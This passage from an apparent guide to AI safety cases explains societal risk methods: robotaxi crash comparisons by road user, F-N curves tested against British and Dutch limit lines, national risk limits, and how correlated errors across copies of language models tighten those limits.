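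Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless car safety, objects for this reason to judging the cars by the total alone. A fleet can improve the overall figure while shifting risk onto vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. In the invented city, the cars' riders gain while people who had no part in the decision lose. Koopman also argues that lives saved elsewhere do not excuse a car that drives negligently in a particular case.

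The objection based on overall benefit is that refusing the fleet would lead to four more deaths a year, since six more occupants would die and two fewer pedestrians would. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road-safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

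A defender of the total can add that most people both walk and ride. Someone who does an average amount of each is safer after the change, even though walking has become more dangerous. This argument is weaker for children, and for people who cannot afford the taxis and so walk everywhere, because they take on the extra risk and get little or none of the protection.

Limits on individual risk do not settle the dispute. If a million people walk in the city, their average risk rises from 4 to 6 in a million a year. Both figures are far below HSE's limit for the public and above the Dutch limit for homes, so the human drivers and the fleet get the same result under either limit. In this range, HSE's framework relies mainly on costs and benefits, and the increase would probably be tolerable under it if the company had done everything reasonably practicable to protect pedestrians.

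That condition matters because there is often a less drastic remedy than banning the fleet. If driving more slowly near crossings brought pedestrian deaths back down to four and added a minute to each trip, the company would have no good reason to accept the two extra deaths. A sensible default for a safety case is to claim that total harm falls and that no exposed group becomes worse off. If the developer can't claim the second part, it should say so and let a regulator decide whether the trade-off is acceptable, since the developer profits from one side of it.

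### Robotaxi crashes by who was hurt

Real robotaxi data look much better than the invented city's, but there is less evidence about people outside the car than the headline figures suggest.

The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 robotaxi crashes they examined, across all companies, met or might have met that standard.

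Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The counts were one for pedestrians, three for cyclists and one for motorcyclists. The cyclist rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, but with only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 60% below the human rate and nearly four times that rate.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It compares the number of crashes in which anyone was injured with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives. In September, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

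The table gives Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so a figure below 1 means Waymo's rate is lower. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Waymo's page does not give them by type of road user, so those in the last column are calculated from its crash counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Road user | Teoh and colleagues: crashes | Ratio to human rate | Waymo: injury crashes (expected from humans) | Ratio to human rate |
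|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 (93) | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 (65) | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 8 (43) | 0.19 (0.08–0.37) |

On the larger dataset, Waymo's cars clearly injure fewer people in all three groups. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, found significant reductions for the same groups at 56.7 million miles. The cyclist figures in the two columns do not contradict each other, because Teoh and colleagues also included crashes without injuries.

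Waymo's benchmark is adjusted upward because about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63. Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer, so the result for pedestrians does not depend on the adjustment.

Empty cars are a bigger problem for the overall figures because they have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect across several robotaxi companies. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

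Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car. It adds that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. This is a fair answer for the overall result, but the pedestrian and cyclist rows are better evidence of the risk to bystanders than any total, because an empty taxi can still run someone over.

None of these comparisons tests a limit on deaths. The human drivers that Teoh and colleagues studied had about 22 fatal crash involvements per billion miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six, and only some of those would kill a pedestrian. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths. A drafter can argue from injuries to deaths, but should make that step a separate claim, supported by evidence about impact speeds.

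The results also cover only one company. Other American operators do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Crash counts leave out harm without a collision, such as a stopped robotaxi delaying an ambulance.

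### Britain's standard for driverless vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a comparison of totals with a standard for the driving itself. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them.

The fleet in the invented city would pass the test of overall road safety, since deaths fell from 14 to 10. It might fail the comparison with careful and competent drivers, because it kills more pedestrians than the existing drivers do, and some of those drivers are drunk or looking at their phones. But the Act does not expressly require a vehicle to match careful drivers separately for each kind of road user. Unless the principles add that requirement, a developer could try to offset the extra pedestrian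 deaths against the fall in occupant deaths.

Waymo's comparison doesn't directly show whether its cars pass the British test either, because it uses average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, as the benchmark. Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, sober driver in studies of collision avoidance, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Even if careful drivers injured pedestrians half as often as average ones, the expected number of such crashes would fall from 93 to about 46, and Waymo's seven would still be 85% fewer.

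## Building an F-N curve and testing it against a limit line

A person's individual risk does not depend on how many other people die in the same accident. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that two accidents can create the same individual risk even if one harms a single person and the other kills more than 100. Societal risk takes the number of deaths into account. It can be shown on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Some regulators draw a limit line on the same graph, and the curve of an acceptable system should not cross it.

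### From a list of accidents to a curve

Suppose an AI agent controls the valves at a plant that stores chlorine. An analyst finds three ways a wrong command could kill people outside the fence. The figures in this example are invented.

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve vents gas beside a footpath | 1 | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 0.001 |
| A pipe leaks towards the nearest houses | 10 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 0.001 |
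| A tank empties upwind of the town | 100 | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 0.001 |

The analyst builds the curve by starting with the worst accident and working down. Only the tank accident kills 100 or more people, so F(100) is 10 in a million a year. The tank and pipe accidents both kill at least ten, so F(10) is 10 + 100 = 110 in a million. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F(1) is 1,110 in a million. Risk documents usually write these figures as 10⁻⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.11 × 10⁻³. The curve is flat between the three points because no accident on the list kills, say, 40 people, so the graph looks like a staircase going down to the right.

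Adding the frequencies together stops a drafter from making a risk look smaller by splitting it up. Suppose the works has ten tanks, and the drafter lists a separate accident for each one, at 1 in a million a year. In a risk matrix, a table many companies use to sort accidents by likelihood and severity, each tank would land in a rarer category than a single entry covering all ten. TU Delft notes that a risk matrix generally leaves out the cumulative effect of several possible events. An F-N curve includes it by adding the ten frequencies, which gives 10 in a million a year.

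The last column of the table adds up to the potential loss of life (PLL), which is the expected number of deaths a year. Here it is 0.003, or three deaths in 1,000 years. Adding up F(N) for every whole number N gives the same answer, because an accident that kills ten people is part of F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(10), and so counts ten times:

0.00111 + (9 × 0.00011) + (90 × 0.00001) = 0.003

PLL is easy to understand and compare, but it doesn't show how large the accidents are. A works whose only possible accident kills one person and has a frequency of 3 in 1,000 a year would also have a PLL of 0.003. For this reason, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* treats the curve as a supplement to any single expected value.

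Before drawing the curve, the analyst has to decide whose deaths to count. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (Duijm, 2009) found that practice differs on whether to include a plant's own workers and those of neighbouring firms. In a safety case covering third parties, the clearest choice is a separate curve for people outside the company, because a combined curve could hide a rise in their deaths if deaths among workers fell.

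Where there are enough accidents, analysts can take the frequencies from records, as in HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, which covers British transport from 1967 to 2001. There is no comparable record of AI agents running chlorine valves, so the frequencies would come from a model of the plant and tests of the agent. The right-hand end of the curve would be the least certain, because nobody can observe a 1 in 100,000 event often enough to check it. According to *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (O'Donnell, 2009), operators may aim for a best estimate from their own site's data, while HSE uses typical industry data and errs on the side of caution. A safety case should state which kind of estimate it gives, since the choice could decide whether the curve crosses the limit line.

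### The British and Dutch limit lines

TU Delft gives the general formula for a limit line:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

The constant C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, and engineers call the line risk neutral. If α is 2, it has to be 100 times rarer, and they call the line risk averse. F-N graphs use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α.

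HSE has published a single point on the graph for Britain. In its 2001 account of tolerable risk, it proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

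A line needs a slope as well as a point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, assumes a slope of −1. Multiplying the number of deaths by the frequency then gives C:

C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

The British limit is therefore 0.01/N. It allows one accident per 100 years that kills at least one person, one per 1,000 years that kills ten or more, and one per 10,000 years that kills 100 or more.

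The slope also affects the limit for small accidents. A line with α = 2 through the same point would have C = 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5, which would allow a fatal accident every two years. It would be stricter than the usual line above 50 deaths and much more lenient below. A drafter who calls a steep line "cautious" should check it across the whole range of accident sizes.

The Dutch line for hazardous installations is 0.001/N². Duijm reviewed practice in several European countries for the Danish authorities and concluded that it had converged on roughly these figures. The next table compares the chlorine works with both lines. All frequencies are per million years.

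| N | Works: F(N) | British limit | Dutch limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,110 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 times the Dutch limit |
| 10 | 110 | 1,000 | 10 | 11 times the Dutch limit |
| 50 | 10 | 200 | 0.4 | 25 times the Dutch limit |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 times the Dutch limit |

The works passes the British test easily, since its curve is at least a factor of nine below the line everywhere. It fails the Dutch test at all four points. The gap between the two lines widens as accidents get larger, from a factor of 10 at one death to a factor of 500 at 50 deaths. To pass the Dutch test, the operator would have to make the tank accident at least 100 times rarer or greatly reduce the number of people it would kill.

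Although the works passes the British limit, the operator would still have to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, because the risk is above the broadly acceptable level. HSE's guidance assumes that this level is about 100 times below the limit, which would be 0.0001/N.

### What happens when a site is over the line

According to O'Donnell, about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion when HSE estimated the societal risk around them. Under its guidance on such sites, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". It asked operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and expected larger reductions when old plants reached the end of their lives. HSE's guidance uses the term "uncomfortably high" for a high societal risk, but "intolerable" for a high individual risk.

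The same guidance prefers PLL to measures that give extra weight to large accidents, because research had cast doubt on such weights. It puts the upper boundary at a PLL of 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years, which is 0.075 deaths a year. That matches a curve that touches the British line at every whole number up to 1,000 deaths:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075

The chlorine works has a PLL of 0.003, which is one twenty-fifth of this boundary. The same sum for the Dutch line comes to only about 0.0016, so a works with a PLL of 0.003 would fail the Dutch test however its deaths were divided between small and large accidents.

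HSE has since withdrawn this guidance but kept the 2001 framework. In June 2025 it was moving the framework onto web pages and did not intend to change its principles. On its current page about how it regulates, HSE says that the framework and its principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them. It also says that the framework is not guidance for the businesses it regulates, and refers readers to the 2001 document. A drafter who uses 0.01/N should therefore cite the 2001 document for the point at 50 deaths and the withdrawn guidance for the slope.

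British companies use the line even though the criteria are not law. Stanley and colleagues, who work as risk consultants, report that sites with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict. They also describe the common mistake of tightening an individual risk limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million because ten people are exposed. The limit on individual risk is the same however many people are exposed. The number of people belongs in the societal calculation, and an analyst who includes it in both may demand expensive protection that neither criterion requires.

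In the Netherlands, the line was a reference for local authorities. They could accept a risk above it if they gave reasons, and TU Delft adds that they also had to justify accepting a risk below it. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, confirms that the line was an orienting value with no hard legal force.

The new Dutch Environment and Planning Act has applied since 1 January 2024, according to a municipal policy paper in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the official gazette. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, written before the Act took effect, explained that the Act would keep the limit on individual risk but replace the societal test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas. In these areas, authorities consider extra protection for new buildings. *Groepsrisico beschouwen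 voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* (den Breejen, 2025) reports that many authorities still look at the level of societal risk when they do so, and questions whether this is useful. The Dutch line remains a good benchmark for a strict criterion, but a safety case should not present it as the current legal limit.

### The objection that limit lines are inconsistent

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and contradictory conclusions. The problem begins with the rule that a system fails if its curve is above the line at any point, which makes the result depend only on the worst point.

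Two invented systems illustrate this. System A can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve, F(N) = 0.0099/N, stays just below the British line. System B can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 110 in a million per year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst point, compared with the limit | 99% | 110% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |
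| PLL (deaths a year) | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| Accidents killing 100 or more, per million years | 99 | 110 |
| Accidents killing 1,000, per million years | 9.9 | 0 |

System B fails, although it would kill about 11 people in 1,000 years on average and System A would kill about 74. A fear of disasters hardly explains the result, because System A is almost as likely to kill 100 or more people and can also kill 1,000, which System B cannot. Høj makes the same point in *F-N Criterion lines* with two systems that both just meet the British line, although one has a PLL of 0.075 and the other 0.01.

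The contradiction appears when an assessor combines systems. Two systems that are each exactly at their limit should together be exactly at their combined limit. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which they are not. One system has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each system is exactly at its limit of 1/N.

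The two systems have a combined limit of 2/N. Accidents that kill ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, and those that kill 100 or more happen 0.01 times a year, against a limit of 0.02. The pair reaches at most 55% of its limit, so it appears to have plenty of margin even though neither system has any on its own. The operator could make both accidents 80% more frequent and still pass. If the assessor instead treated the pair as one system with a limit of 1/N, the pair would fail, because 0.11 is above the limit of 0.1 for accidents that kill ten or more.

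In the chemical industry, HSE limits such choices by defining what counts as one activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, or a whole pipeline. An AI agent has no comparable physical boundary, so a developer could assess one installation, one customer's agents or every copy of a model. The test result might change with that choice even if the risk stayed the same.

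Evans and Verlander's alternative is to minimise expected disutility, which means average harm. The analyst gives each size of accident a harm score, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If the score is simply the number of deaths, the total is the PLL. In the example from Evans and Høj, each system scores 1 (0.1 × 10 and 0.01 × 100) and the pair scores 2, so the total is the same whether the analyst assesses the systems separately or together.

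The method can still give extra weight to disasters. Suppose the harm score is the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people scores 10,000. At the chlorine works, the valve then scores 0.001, the pipe 0.01 and the tank 0.1, so the tank accounts for 90% of the total. System A scores about 20 and System B scores 1.1. A regulator who worries about disasters would therefore have more reason to reject System A, even though it passes the limit line.

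The mathematical objection seems correct, and PLL or another expected harm score is the better way to choose between two designs. But a reviewer would lose information if the safety case gave only the score, so the F-N curve is useful even without a limit line. O'Donnell's comparison of risk measures rates PLL as easier to understand and the F-N curve as more informative. An HSE planner can see from the curve whether most of the risk comes from frequent small accidents or rare large ones. This matters for an AI system too, because a developer might prevent small accidents by fixing ordinary errors but need a physical barrier against a large one.

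### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

The usual argument for a steep line is that a disaster does more harm than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. TU Delft compares 1,000 deaths in one explosion with 1,000 deaths in separate road crashes, and suggests that people may judge them differently. NIPV's account of the older Dutch rules describes societal risk as a possible measure of disruption to society.

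A British example is the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed about 30 people. HSE (2025) reports that the crash led to a public inquiry and doubts about the rail industry and the regulator, and that HSE faced major costs and staffing changes. The PLL includes none of these effects.

The evidence that people object to the number of deaths in itself is weaker. O'Donnell summarises a literature review that found little sign of it. It found that people react more strongly to some kinds of accident because they dread them or because they seem to warn of future danger, and that people want more prevention where a business or the government might be to blame. In a further study for HSE, consultants found some support for considering the size of accidents in decisions, but the balance of opinion was against building it into the numerical estimates.

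A canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993 fits this explanation. Four young people died, and according to HSE, the government then introduced licensing for commercial adventure activities, even though few people had died in them before. HSE attributed public support for the rules to the very high standard of care people expect of such providers. A steep limit line would have given this accident little extra weight, because N was only 4.

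The same could happen with AI. If one agent's error kills one person, people might suspect that every other copy has the same fault and lose confidence in all of them. A steep limit line wouldn't capture that harm, because it gives extra weight only to accidents that kill many people.

Steep lines also imply extraordinarily high values for the harm done by large accidents, which few people who choose α = 2 can have in mind. Høj values each death at 7 million Swiss francs and treats the slope as a measure of how much worse large accidents are. With α = 2, an accident that kills 100 people has to cause more than 69 billion francs of harm beyond the value of the lives, and one that kills 1,000 has to cause nearly 7 trillion. Høj puts the world's yearly economic output at less than 100 trillion.

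Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences and including them directly. For the chlorine works, these might include evacuating the town and shutting other plants that use the same agent. The estimates will be rough, but an exponent of 2 is also rough, and a reviewer has no way to check it. With separate estimates, a drafter can give evidence for each effect and a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

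Strict limits can also be defended without adding up harm. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, Schaerlaekens (2025) applies three rules from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in order of priority: dismiss unrealistic possibilities, avoid catastrophes, then minimise the expected number of deaths. Someone who accepts this order would not accept a realistic possibility of catastrophe in order to lower the expected number of deaths.

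Schaerlaekens, who works for the government of Flanders in Belgium, uses the rules to explain the Flemish limit line, which stops at 1,000 casualties. A hazardous site that could have a larger accident exceeds the criterion, however low the probability. Critics find it illogical to end a line about probabilities with a rule that disregards them. They also complain that a company gets no credit for measures that make such an accident less likely. Schaerlaekens replies that the cap makes sense if avoiding catastrophes comes first.

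The difficulty is then deciding which accidents are "realistic", because the cap doesn't apply to any accident the analyst leaves out as too far-fetched. Schaerlaekens accepts this and suggests telling people which scenarios the assessment includes and which it leaves out. That advice is especially useful for AI, where experts disagree widely about which catastrophes are realistic. A safety case could list every rejected scenario beside the curve, with the reason for rejecting it.

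### Using the lines for AI systems

HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for, say, a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A chlorine works is still a major industrial installation when an AI agent runs its valves, so the criterion is a reasonable test there. It is much harder to justify for most other AI systems.

The taxi company that considered night-vision cameras expected its driverless fleet to kill 0.5 pedestrians a year, one at a time. The British line allows an activity one fatal accident in 100 years, so the fleet exceeds it by a factor of 50. Human drivers who killed 14 people a year in the same city, in separate crashes, would exceed it by a factor of 1,400. Both would fail the test, so it would not help in choosing between them. HSE set its point for one industrial site, and a city's traffic is a far larger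 activity.

Schaerlaekens describes similar mistakes outside AI. Some Dutch researchers applied the societal limit for chemical sites to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and concluded that the airport exceeded it, although the government had decided that the criterion did not apply there. In Flanders, practitioners have applied the limit for large chemical sites to filling stations and wind turbines. Larger activities have more accidents, and they may also bring more benefit. What people accept also depends on the alternatives, since planners can keep new houses away from a chemical plant but can't keep pedestrians away from every road.

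An AI developer who borrows a line should therefore justify the value of C for their own activity. The Dutch line has an advantage here because researchers showed how to derive such a limit from a national total. The developer should also give the British and Dutch results side by side where both are relevant. If the system passes one and fails the other, as the chlorine works does, the safety case needs an argument beyond the calculation about how much weight large accidents deserve.

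### Curves for money and other losses

The horizontal axis can show harms other than deaths. Duijm notes that analysts can use the number of people injured or the extent of environmental damage. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* calls the version that measures monetary loss an FD curve, where D stands for damage. This version suits third parties such as firms.

Suppose an agent that works on the open internet can damage outside firms' servers in three ways. Again, the figures are invented.

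| Damage | Yearly frequency | Frequency of this loss or a larger one | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 1 | 1.0101 | €10,000 |
| €1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.0101 | €10,000 |
| €100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | €10,000 |

The expected loss is €30,000 a year, which a developer could easily pay. The curve also shows about a 1 in 100 chance each year that the agent causes at least €1 million of damage. A developer who claimed only a small average loss would leave out this risk.

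The fictional robot maker RobotCorp counts a loss above $10 million as unacceptable harm, so its safety case in effect checks one point on such a curve. A fuller claim would set a frequency limit for each of several sizes of loss, such as $10,000, $1 million and $10 million. The developer would have to propose those limits, because the British and Dutch lines cover only deaths. It could start from the losses that the firms in the register can absorb and the amount that the developer or its insurer would repay.

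Adding up financial losses also takes more care than adding up deaths. A loss of €1 million could be €1,000 for each of 1,000 firms, most of which would recover within days, or it could fall on one small shop and bankrupt it. Both appear at the same place on the curve, so the developer still needs a separate limit for each firm.

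## Dividing a risk limit among many copies of one system

TU Delft gives the example of a fairly safe car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a death through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 of them in the Netherlands, they cause 0.01 deaths a year, or one death a century. If it sells 10 million, they cause 100 deaths a year, although each car is just as safe for its owner.

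A risk limit for one chemical plant doesn't limit the total risk from many copies of a system. The Dutch limit allows an installation a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a fatal accident. If each of 10 million cars is 100 times below that limit, every car would pass, even though the fleet would be expected to have about 100 fatal accidents a year.

For bystanders, the limit on individual risk helps a little, because a pedestrian is exposed to every car in the neighbourhood. If the number of driverless taxis in the street sweeper's district rises tenfold, the sweeper's risk rises roughly tenfold, from 5 to 50 in a million a year. But if the company expands into nine similar cities instead, each sweeper's risk is still about 5 in a million, and the extra deaths show up only in a total for the whole fleet.

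### A limit for the whole country

The Dutch flood-protection advisers who proposed the policy factor β also proposed a national limit for each activity. They reasoned that local developments could add up to a risk that the country as a whole would not accept. TU Delft gives the limit as:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100 × β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year in the whole country, which is the PLL. σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number varies around that average. The constant k sets how much this variation counts, and the advisers proposed 3. Activities that people choose freely have a higher β, so they are allowed a larger total.

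For a site with only one possible accident, which has a yearly probability p and kills exactly n people, the standard deviation comes from:

σ² = p(1 − p)n²

A system with a 1 in 100 chance a year of killing one person and a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing 100 people both have an expected 0.01 deaths a year. The standard deviation, σ, is 0.1 for the first and 1.0 for the second. With k = 3, the left-hand side of the limit (expected deaths plus kσ) is 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second.

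TU Delft's textbook misprints n² as n in this formula, and its table gives wrong standard deviations for the same two systems. A drafter who used the misprinted formula would derive a limit line with a slope of −1 instead of −2.

### Dividing the limit among independent sites

Suppose the country has M sites with the same possible accident, and an accident at one site does not affect the chance of an accident at another. The expected deaths add up, and so do the variances (σ²). Since p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, which gives:

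E(N) = Mpn

σ(N) ≈ n√(Mp)

If accidents are rare enough, σ is much larger than E, and the analyst can ignore E. The limit then becomes k × n√(Mp) ≤ 100β, or:

p ≤ C / n², where C = (100β / (k√M))²

This is a limit line with α = 2. The slope is steep because the method measures variation with the standard deviation. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and M = 1,000, C is 0.001, which is the Dutch line for hazardous installations. TU Delft also applies the method to the country's roughly 100 dike rings (areas enclosed by flood defences), where β = 0.1 gives a C of 0.11, about 110 times looser.

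The match with the chemical line is weaker support than it seems. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood policy, the line was originally for filling stations that sell liquefied gas, and regulators later extended it to all major-hazard sites. The value 0.03 is also missing from the advisers' table of policy factors, so someone may have chosen it to reproduce the existing line. For a factory, β is 0.01 in TU Delft's table but 0.1 in *Safety Standards of Flood Defenses* (Vrijling, Schweckendiek and Kanning, 2011). Because C depends on the square of β, that difference changes the limit by a factor of 100.

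Ignoring E is also a mistake for a large fleet with frequent small accidents. For the 10 million cars, with β = 1, the short formula gives C = 0.00011, which would allow about 1,100 deaths a year. Each car's risk of 0.00001 is well below C, but the full criterion gives 100 + (3 × 10) = 130, which is above the limit of 100, so the fleet fails. The short formula is reliable only if the expected number of accidents a year, across all sites, is far below k², which here is 9. A safety case for driverless cars should therefore use the full criterion.

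### When copies fail together

Flood planners could not assume that their sites were independent. In 1953, a storm broke through Dutch defences in about 140 places, across about ten of today's dike rings. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* calls this "cumulation", a term from the insurance industry. Its simplest example has two dike rings that each flood with probability P, killing N people. If they never flood together, there is a probability 2P of a disaster that kills N people, and if they always flood together, there is a probability P of one that kills 2N. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases.

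The Dutch formula for C does not cover this case. The extension below is a new calculation, which uses the standard rule for the variance of a sum. Let ρ be the correlation between accidents at any two copies in the same year. The variance of the total then grows by a factor of 1 + (M − 1)ρ, and C shrinks by the same factor:

C = (100β / (k√M))² / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The table uses 1,000 copies, with β = 0.03 and k = 3 as before.

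| ρ | C shrinks by a factor of | C | Limit for each copy on an accident that kills ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻³ | Once in 100,000 years |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Once in 1.1 million years |
| 0.1 | 101 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Once in 10 million years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Once in 100 million years |

For rare accidents, if a particular copy has an accident, ρ is roughly the chance that any given other copy also has one that year. The factor in the second column is the average number of copies that have an accident in such a year, including the first. At ρ = 0.01, about ten other copies also have accidents that year, on average. With a million copies, the same correlation would divide C by about 10,000.

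A reviewer who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to tighten the limit in this way, because correlation does not change that number. Two dike rings that flood together also do no worse against a line with α = 1 than two that flood separately. The stricter limit makes sense only if large accidents deserve extra weight, and whether they do is disputed.

Correlated failures can make a claim easier to meet. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of any fatal accident in its fleet is below 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 independent copies, each copy's chance has to be below about 1 in a million. If all the copies always fail together, each copy's chance only has to be below 1 in 1,000, but the accident would be 1,000 times as large. RobotCorp's main claim has this weakness because it limits the chance of unacceptable harm but not its size.

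### How often language models make the same mistakes

Chemical plants differ in age, equipment and staff, so many of the faults at one plant don't exist at another. Copies of one AI model have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so they share any flaw in those weights. Developers also tend to update the copies together. A faulty update, or an attack that works on one copy, could therefore affect them all. This puts the copies closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

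In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how often copies fail together on the same input. They gave language models a record of the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and asked which signalling convention each player was using. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11% of the players it had evidence on. Three independent readers with that error rate would all be wrong about the same player 0.15% of the time, but three copies of Opus were all wrong 9% of the time. When one copy made a mistake, three other copies all made it too in 78% of cases, which implies a correlation between pairs of at least about 0.75.

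Greater accuracy reduced these joint failures less than it reduced single errors. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, gave wrong answers for 32% of the players, and three copies were all wrong 16% of the time. Opus made about two-thirds fewer errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies failed together only about 43% less often. Having Opus reason for longer did not make its copies more independent.

The problem also arises when language models grade answers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven smaller models judge ten times whether each answer was correct. On their main test set, the correlation between a model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Using the same factor, 1 + (M − 1)ρ, they calculated that ten judgements contained as much information as one or two independent ones.

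Using models from several developers helps only partly, because their errors are still correlated. On estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three companies, and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

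Some of this agreement arises because certain questions are hard, or certain wrong answers tempting, for almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this across 38 models and found a smaller excess agreement, of roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. A safety case should not make this correction, because two agents that both fail in the same difficult situation still cause two accidents.

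These studies gave every model the same input, but deployed copies mostly face different situations, so the drafter should not use 0.75 unadjusted in the formula. Suppose a situation that makes one copy fail would also make another copy fail 78% of the time if it faced it, but only 2% of the other copies face it in the same year. Then ρ is about 0.016, and with 1,000 copies C shrinks by a factor of about 17. But a faulty update could put every copy in the same situation within a day. The drafter should therefore estimate ρ separately for local causes and for shared ones, such as updates, attacks and outages.

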